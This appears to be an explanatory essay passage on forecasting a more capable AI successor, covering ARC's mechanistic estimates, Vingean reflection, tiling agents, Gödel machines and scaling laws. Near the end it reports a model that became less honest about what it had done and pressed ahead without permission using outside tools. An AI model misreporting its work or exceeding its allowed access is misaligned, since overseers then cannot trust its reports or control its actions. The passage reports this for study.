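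Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the third and higher orders that speeds up the calculation by a factor of about n. They prove that the method then takes on the order of n/ε^2 steps, a factor of n fewer than sampling. The proof covers networks of fixed depth that use polynomials in place of ReLU, and it applies only to estimates with a squared error of at most about 1/n^2. At a width of 256, that is a typical error of about 0.004, in units where a single output varies by about 1. For cruder estimates, they prove only that their method matches sampling.

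They also tested the method on ReLU networks with a width of 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions of the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

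The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last operation so that the average became the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3. One version of their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. A sample of that size is useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, because it will usually contain no cases, and a single case makes the estimate far too high. For probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, this version's typical error was still under 30%. It remained the best of the methods they compared until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

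All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, acknowledges that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming work could fix this.

### Deeper networks

The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Each layer adds to the approximation error, and tracking more cumulants helps only if the network is wide enough for its depth. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

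To look for better methods, ARC organised a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first round with prizes used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. For the next round, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

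The change seems to have worked. In September 2026, the contestant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that cumulant methods beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200 on the new networks, measured by squared error multiplied by computation used. The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, but 504aldo's version needed only a quarter of the permitted amount. Part of the reduction came from describing the effects of early layers in less and less detail as the calculation moved to later ones. Claude wrote all the code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments.

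For random networks, the better method depends on the network's shape. A forecaster would have to know which method suits its successor, and today's successors are deep networks.

### An average can be cheap when a single answer isn't

On random networks, these estimates take less computation only when compared with sampling, which runs the network thousands or millions of times. None of them takes much less than a single run. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, one run takes about 330,000 multiplications, because it uses each weight once. Even the crudest version of cumulant propagation, which tracks little more than the averages, has to use each weight. Tracking second-order cumulants takes as much computation as hundreds of runs.

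The predecessor with a budget of 10^9 steps can run its successor only once, so at best it could make the crudest kind of estimate. A thousandfold advantage over sampling helps when the alternative is a million runs, but not when the forecaster doesn't have enough steps for a second run.

A precise average also leaves single outputs almost as uncertain as before. In the random networks, an output typically differs from its average by about 1, so a forecaster that predicted one output from the average would typically be off by about 1, even if it knew the average to six decimal places. Similarly, a 10% probability of a 7 is accurate for distant digits of π as a group, but a forecaster can't use it to work out any one digit. To get one digit, or the successor's answer to problem 417, the forecaster may still have to do the whole calculation.

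The successor's test score falls somewhere between these cases. It is an average over so few problems that running the successor on all of them gives the score exactly. The estimators described here also need a formula for how the inputs are distributed, and exam questions don't come with one. A researcher at ARC suggests fitting such a formula to real examples, then computing the network's average from it. ARC has worked through this method only for simple cases, such as inputs from a normal distribution with an unknown mean.

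### Trained networks

Wu and colleagues point out that if the matching sampling principle holds for trained networks, we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

So far, ARC can do this only for tiny trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest takes two numbers and has 10 parameters. It compares two internal scores, whose difference is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions of the input plane. ARC's researchers checked each region and found that the network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it weighs the two numbers equally to within about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when they are almost the same. From this the researchers calculated an error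 rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method soon fails. For a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input, ARC roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections for the same approach, and nobody at ARC could turn the partial explanation into an estimate of accuracy as good as sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough, even though the network is billions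 of times smaller than the largest language models.

Rare events are again more promising. *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk on research from ARC, reports that methods using a network's internal workings beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from small trained transformers.

Cumulant propagation doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops these. Wu and colleagues may have seen this effect when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights were no longer random.

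ARC hopes to solve the problem with advice about which cumulants to track, updated at every step of training. The finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its text beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. A researcher at ARC concludes that an estimator can't work for every possible network from the weights alone, and that it will have to follow the training process and record each structure as it forms.

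A predecessor that trains its own successor could keep such a record. But the record comes from training, so the estimate would arrive too late to help the predecessor decide whether to train the successor. ARC also allows the search for an explanation to take about as long as training, which would double the computation needed to build the successor. That much extra computation wouldn't be worthwhile for a single test of 10^12 steps, but it might be for learning the probability of a catastrophe too rare to show up in any test.

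Nobody can work out a current model's success rate from how the model operates. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers giving randomly generated mathematics problems to GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's language models. Scaling laws can extrapolate its success rate from smaller models, but finding the actual rate requires running the model and counting. Christiano thinks an explanation very likely exists, but he sees a less than even chance that finding one is not much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

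## Can one predict that a smarter successor will succeed without predicting what it will do?

Unlike the diagonal program, most successors aren't designed to contradict a forecast. But there is a different limit on forecasting any program that is better than its forecaster at some task, such as chess.

### The argument from skill

A system that can't play chess as well as a stronger player in time t can't name all of that player's moves in time t, because if it could, it could play equally well by making those moves.

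The idea goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's conclusion that extrapolation fails when writers imagine intelligences greater than their own.

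Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a principle about AI in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain it using a parent agent that builds a successor. If the parent could check what the successor would do in every scenario, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the parent. In LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* (2016), Yudkowsky draws the design consequence that an agent has to approve its successor without knowing the successor's exact future actions.

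Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", though statistical forecasts could still do better than chance. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

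The argument fails for tasks that the forecaster can already do perfectly. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat someone who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

### How much the argument rules out

A reader commenting on that article objects that people could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by working through its program on paper. They could, but if the program took 10^9 steps per move, a person doing one step a second would need 32 years to work out one move. The argument therefore needs a time limit on the prediction, which is enough to answer the objection.

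The time limit also shows that the argument doesn't establish that forecasting a successor must take about as long as running it. The argument implies only that the forecast needs at least as much computation as the most efficient program that could play equally well, which may be far less than the successor uses. If the successor takes 10^9 steps per move and a better-written program could play equally well in 10^7, the argument allows a forecast in 10^7 steps.

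It also concerns the full sequence of moves. A beginner can forecast a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, or when the opponent has left a queen undefended. But if a forecaster has a 95% chance of getting each move right and its errors are independent, it will get all 40 of a player's moves in a game right only 13% of the time. Someone who followed its forecasts would depart from the grandmaster's play about twice a game, which could easily be enough to lose.

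The same reasoning limits how many of the successor's answers the predecessor can forecast on the test of 1,000 problems. Suppose no program the predecessor could write would get more than 400 problems right within 10^9 steps, and the successor gets 700 right. Let k be the number of the successor's answers that the predecessor can forecast correctly within the same 10^9 steps. The successor got at most 300 of these wrong, so at least k − 300 are right. The predecessor could submit its forecasts as its own answers and score at least k − 300. Since it can't score more than 400, k is at most 700.

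The forecasts must therefore miss at least 300 of the successor's answers, because the two scores differ by 300. They could still match the other 700 answers, and the argument does not rule out forecasting the successor's score of 700.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches among possibilities they find hard to handle, so superior skill isn't the only thing that makes moves hard to forecast.

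### Sure of the win, unsure of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines an amateur trying to guess Kasparov's next move. The amateur can only pick the move that looks best to them, and would pick the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes the amateur's forecast of who will win, but not their forecast of any move.

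Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As a program becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome they lead to. The article illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

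The observer should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program makes it. An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably exploits something the observer missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An observer with enough computing power to work out where each sequence of moves would lead could not hold these different expectations.

The Elo system estimates chess players' skill from their past results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. For a 400-point advantage, this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Calculating this forecast takes a few arithmetic operations and doesn't involve analyzing any chess positions.

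A longer match makes the winner easier to forecast but the full list of moves harder. If no games are drawn, the weaker player has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of winning most of 11 games. If the stronger player makes 40 moves in each game, a match has 440 of its moves to predict, and the forecaster that is right about each move 95% of the time would get them all right in about one match in 6 billion.

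However, a successor that has never played has no rating, and getting one requires running it in games. Elo therefore saves computation only after those games.

Deep Blue's programmers also had reason to expect strong play because they knew how the program searched through possible continuations of a game. According to LessWrong's article, this gave them a well-justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. But they had the same reason in 1996, when Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov. From knowing how the program worked, they could predict that it would play toward a win, but not whether it would play well enough to beat the champion.

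### Proving something about every action

Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent, particularly a successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, studied it because the safety of a self-improving system depends on how well each version judges the next. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the usual model of a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility doesn't fit the problem. An agent that obeyed standard probability theory would know all its successor's moves as soon as it read the successor's program, just as it would already know every digit of π.

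MIRI's researchers instead studied agents that use formal proofs. The designer proves two statements about the successor:

1. For every action, if the successor takes it, the successor has first checked that it meets the goal.
2. For every action that passes the check, the action does meet the goal.

Together, these statements imply that every action the successor takes will meet the goal. The designer refers to the successor's actions only through quantifiers such as "for every", without naming a specific action. The first statement may follow from a few lines at the end of the successor's program that discard any action that fails the check. The designer can then ignore how the successor came up with the action, even if that took nearly all of its running time.

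These statements don't guarantee success, because a successor that rejected every action would satisfy both. The designer also has to prove that the successor will find an action that passes.

Such a proof can be much shorter than the run. For example, a program can look for a factor of a number N by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on up to √N, stopping at the first one that divides N. If N has 40 digits, this can take up to 10^20 divisions, or about 3,000 years at a billion a second. But it takes only a few lines to prove that the program will find a factor of every N that isn't prime. Whenever the program reaches a number k, no number from 2 to k − 1 divides N. This is true at the start, and each failed division makes it true for the next k, so by induction it stays true however many divisions the program makes. Every N that isn't prime has a factor no larger than √N, so the program will find one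 by the time it has tried every number up to √N.

The program's text contains the loop only once, so the proof has to deal with it only once. The length of the proof therefore depends on the text and not on how many times the loop runs. The proof also doesn't show what the factor of any particular N is.

Not every program allows this. A method that could quickly prove the exact output of any program would be a fast general forecaster, which the diagonal program rules out. A designer can improve the odds by building the successor so that the important facts about it have short proofs.

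An agent could use these proofs to build a successor, which could use them to build its own, and so on. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this an agent tiling itself, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. When the check consists of the successor's own proofs, statement 2 amounts to saying that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent with the same axioms can't prove this in general. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

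Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments with a particular causal structure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

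### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial text, what is known about the environment, and the rewards and penalties for events, including the penalty for computation.

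The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program and a proof that running it at a certain time leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the software unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewriting program, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The unchanged software would keep searching for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting.

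The machine doesn't have to calculate either expected reward, only prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the negligible time needed to install the change. Schmidhuber also considers a version of the machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove harmless.

In the running example, a predecessor could prove something similar about a simple kind of successor. Suppose the successor first answers each problem exactly as the predecessor would and checks the answer. It takes extra steps only when the check fails, and changes its answer only if it finds one that passes. If the check is reliable, a short proof establishes, without a trial run, that the successor will score at least as high as the predecessor on any test. But the proof doesn't establish whether the extra steps would add 500 points or none, so the predecessor can't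 tell from it whether they are worth taking.

Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. Trying all possible proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead looks for a program that prints the proof, using Levin's method of running all programs side by side. With 16 instructions to choose from, a program of ten instructions gets about one of every 16^10 steps, or roughly one in 10^12. If it needs 1,000 steps to print its proof, the search takes about 10^15 steps, a thousand times as many as the successor's whole test. This calculation doesn't depend on how long the successor runs, so the search could still save time on a much longer run.

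Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. The machine can also observe part of its own memory and use what it finds as a fact in a proof. He allows this partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out its output.

MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Formal proofs are particularly poorly suited to trained neural networks. ARC could not fully explain even a network with 432 parameters, and proving that one large model will outperform another would be much harder.

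### Knowing what the successor is trying to do

Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written that goal into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this kind of knowledge isn't available for trained systems. If a system's "goal" is only a summary of how it tends to behave, we have to predict its behaviour before we can know its goal. If the goal is something the system learned in training, it may differ from the one its developers intended. A robot that learned to find a red square in a maze might have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it would paint the ground if someone gave it red paint. A more capable robot with the same preference would paint more of the ground.

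They grant that a goal written directly into the system would solve the problem, but they see no reason to expect the most capable systems to have one. A hand-written check can still do part of the job. If a trained network proposes factors of N and an ordinary program releases them only if their product is N, every released answer is correct, whatever the network's goal. This works only if a program can check whether the output is what the designer wants.

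Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that it may be impossible to forecast even whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. But if a simple method could predict whether the system would act safely, the system could apply the method to itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such method exists.

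They support the assumption only by its intuitive appeal, and it is much less plausible for predicting a property of the result than for predicting the exact result. For example, if a system releases only factors it has checked, one can be certain before it starts that any factors it releases will be correct, without knowing which ones they will be. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the kind of forecast sought in Vingean reflection.

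A more serious difficulty is that the designer must be able to describe success. In chess, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, however strange the moves are. Elsewhere, the successor may use facts that its designer doesn't know. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to showing the blueprint for an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who might not recognise it as a way to cool a room. That person could still check whether the room got cooler, but wouldn't know to ask whether the refrigerant was poisonous. Yampolskiy adds that there are countless ways to reach any desirable result, and most of them have harmful side effects. A correct forecast that the successor will reach its goal doesn't cover side effects that the designer left out of the goal.

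Some forecasts hold even when the designer lacks the right concepts. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who replied to Vinge that the laws of physics rule out some futures no matter how intelligent the machines are. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected economic rationality to make competing agents partly predictable. These forecasts take almost no computation, but they apply equally to every capable successor, so they can't help a system choose between two designs.

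## How well do small models forecast the scores of larger ones?

To choose between designs, AI developers train small versions of each, measure how the results improve with model size, and extrapolate to the size they want. The curve they fit to the small runs is called a scaling law.

In the running example, the successor already existed, and a forecast would save the 10^12 steps of testing it. A language model has to be trained before it can be tested, and training usually takes far more computation than a test, so developers want a forecast before they train the full-sized model.

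### Extrapolating the loss

Training loss extrapolates best. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 3.08 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4.6%, and a loss of 2.46 to about 8.5%.

The most widely used formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write with different letters, is

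L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers find E and the other four constants by fitting the formula to small runs.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. If the developer always divides the budget between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law in the total number of operations, C:

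L = E + a/C^b

Suppose three small runs of 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 operations end with losses of 3.80, 3.40 and 3.08. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the next three lower it by about 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. A run of 10^23 operations should therefore end with a loss of about 2.46. If the increases went on forever, the loss would approach 1.80, which is E.

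OpenAI made this method famous in 2023, when it reported that much smaller runs had accurately forecast the final loss of its GPT-4 model.

The method is sensitive to small errors. If the third run had ended at 3.09 instead of 3.08, the forecast for 10^23 operations would change by 0.06, to 2.52, and the limit E would change by 0.22, to 2.02. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real runs. They fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, and the laws agreed well near the data but had very different values of E.

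Mistakes in small training runs have misled developers. The influential 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the 2020 paper trained their models on too little text.

Lourie and colleagues blame most such failures on poor tuning. Small models are especially sensitive to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it did not extrapolate well to the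 larger models. They needed 256 combinations for the law to extrapolate accurately.

This much tuning is practical at the smallest sizes. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations takes 0.4% of the computation of the billion-parameter run at 4 million parameters, and a quarter of it at 34 million.

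Even a well-tuned law may not show which of two designs is better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their numbers before each layer's main computation with ones that rescale them afterwards. Rescaling first worked better over the range of sizes they trained. But when they let each design have its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed, putting rescaling afterwards ahead at sizes larger than any they had tested. When they assumed both designs had the same E, rescaling first stayed ahead. They chose rescaling first partly because the other design was harder to tune at every stage.

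### Why test scores are harder to extrapolate

Developers care about the loss mainly because it tends to fall as models become more capable. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. The link is much weaker when the training data differ. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' ranking on hard reasoning tests, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

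Extrapolating test scores directly from small models to larger ones is often unreliable because many scores don't follow a smooth curve. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Small models' scores can be a poor guide to larger models' scores partly because of how tests award points. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If successive models get each step right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, they solve the problem about 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 30 such problems, the first two models would probably both score zero, although the second is clearly better.

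When small models all score zero on a test, their scores show no trend to extrapolate, and a forecast based on them can be badly wrong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

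If the small models already score well above chance, direct extrapolation can work. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If a model's score rises from 20% to 40% when its training budget grows tenfold, −ln Q falls from 1.61 to 0.92, or to 57% of its earlier value. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 0.52, which is a score of about 59%.

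Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, leaving out scores less than five percentage points above chance. For runs up to 6.7 times larger, the average error over twelve tests was 2 points. The error on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, was 5.6 points. These are good forecasts, but the largest run in the fit took about 15% of the computation of the largest run forecast.

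After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on skills such as following instructions and solving problems. This post-training can change its scores a lot, even for the same original training budget. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined about 7,000 models to find what score post-training can achieve for a given original budget. For each of six tests, they fitted a curve that 98% of the models should fall below, then checked it against models released later.

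On four of the tests, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. The curve for difficult mathematics kept rising, so later models beat it more often than predicted. Post-training also matters most in mathematics, where models without it score far below the curve. On a test of professional knowledge, those models already score close to the curve. A developer could therefore forecast the results of pretraining correctly and still badly underestimate the finished model's mathematics score. The study compared models with similar budgets, so it shows how well these curves hold over time, not how well they extrapolate to larger models.

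### Hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues deal with scores of zero by making the test easier, so that even small models get some answers right. They give each model varying amounts of help, from none to nearly everything it needs, and measure how the score changes with both the amount of help and the size of the model.

They tried three kinds of hint:

1. Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution.
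2. Masking shows it the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden.
3. Logit mixing lets a stronger model, called the teacher, influence each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score before choosing one. This method multiplies the teacher's scores by the hint level, H, and adds them to the model's own.

The forecast comes from a single formula for all models and hint levels:

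score = max(F, L + (U − L) · σ(β1·c + β2·H + β3))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of the training budget, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that can solve almost nothing, and L and U set the bottom and top of the curve.

The formula works because it treats hints as interchangeable with computation at a fixed rate. For example, if β1 is 1 and β2 is 2, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect on the score as training with ten times as much computation. The scores of small models with large hints therefore help predict the scores of large models without hints. To make the forecast, the researchers fit the constants to the small models, then set H to 0 and c to the target model's compute budget.

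The main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained in the same way using 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Without hints, every model below 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, the models trained with at most 10^20 operations forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

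Hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of post-trained models on GSM8K, AIME and the difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The forecasts with hints averaged the results of truncation and masking, which don't need a teacher.

To get the 3-point result, the researchers trained three copies of each smaller Delphi model from different random starting points and averaged their scores. Over nine forecasts based on different numbers of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. With only one copy of most models, it was 10.2 points.

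Logit mixing also relied on a teacher that had the full solution to every problem and was already much better at the test than the small models. An older model was a good enough teacher for GSM8K, but a developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger teacher to use. When van Adrichem and colleagues instead gave the solutions to a teacher from the same model family, the forecasts were poor. Truncation and masking avoid this difficulty, but they still require worked solutions, which are hard to obtain for problems that nobody can yet solve.

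### What the forecast costs

The largest run in the 3-point forecast used 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the target's 10^23. Even if the fit had needed 30 runs of that size, together they would have used only 3% of the target's training computation.

But running the finished model takes much less computation still. A model with 25 billion parameters, like the largest Delphi model, performs about 5 × 10^10 operations per token when it answers a question. If it writes 500 tokens for each of 1,000 problems, the test takes 2.5 × 10^16 operations. One small training run of 10^20 operations takes 4,000 times as many. So the forecast saves a great deal of computation, but only if the successor hasn't been trained yet.

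The forecast also covers only the average score, and forecasting single answers requires other methods. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale even as the average improved smoothly.

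A scaling law forecast relies on a trend in the small models continuing in the large one. Unlike the mechanistic estimates ARC is looking for, it doesn't use any understanding of how the network works.

### Forecasting a run that has already started

Some of the methods that seem most accurate use the beginning of a training run to forecast the rest. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network forecasts a new model's later scores from its scores during the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens.

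The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve that predicts score from loss. The curve had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. Their network also gave a range for each forecast, which was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time. It did so 77.6% of the time, so the network was only slightly overconfident.

Forecasting a run's final score from its first fifth is much easier than forecasting a large model's score from small ones. The developer must still complete that fifth, so the forecast can reduce the computation by at most a factor of five. It can still help a developer decide which runs to stop early. When Hu and colleagues used the network to predict which of two competing models would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time.

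Patel and colleagues get more information from a weak model by testing how well it predicts a good solution instead of having it write one. At each token of the solution, they record measurements such as whether the token was among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict steps in someone else's solution, and this ability improves gradually.

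Patel and colleagues tested the method on the choice of training data. Other researchers had already trained billion-parameter models on each of 25 collections of text, so the true ranking was known. Using models with only 4 million parameters, which took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the larger ones, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly. Ranking the collections by the small models' own test scores took about 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. A developer choosing between designs may need only a reliable ranking.

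The same measurements also helped to forecast scores within a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The method used the first 80,000 training steps to forecast scores at step 1.4 million, with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. The typical error was 5.9 points for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 points for forecasts from the amount of computation. But the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and Patel and colleagues don't know whether the curves they fitted to this run would hold across models of different sizes.

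### A better score and worse behaviour

A developer may forecast a successor's capabilities correctly and still be unable to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model fell short of its safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

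Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it had become more prone to pressing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

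OpenAI learned this by testing the finished model, after it had paid for the training. It had been aiming for an October release, so it presumably hadn't expected these results. A scaling law for the model's capabilities would not have given any warning, since its capabilities did improve. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints might eventually help developers predict and control behaviour such as cheating on tasks, but they haven't tested this.

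### Forecasts with a date

People often judge how predictable AI is by forecasts of what models will be able to do by a certain date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

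AI also progressed faster than Todd himself forecast in March 2025, when he published figures for what it would be able to do by the end of 2026.

A forecast like this must predict both how a model's score depends on its training budget and methods, and how much developers will spend and what they will invent by the forecast date. In the earlier example using Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the score was 40% at one budget and 59% at ten times that budget. A forecaster who knew the formula exactly but expected the smaller budget would be wrong by 19 percentage points if developers spent ten times as much.

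Todd's error doesn't show that small models are a poor guide to large ones, because he estimated where existing trends would lead by the end of the year rather than fitting a law to small versions of the 2026 models. He was right that progress would keep coming from the four sources he had listed, such as larger training runs and giving models more time to think, but he underestimated their combined effect.

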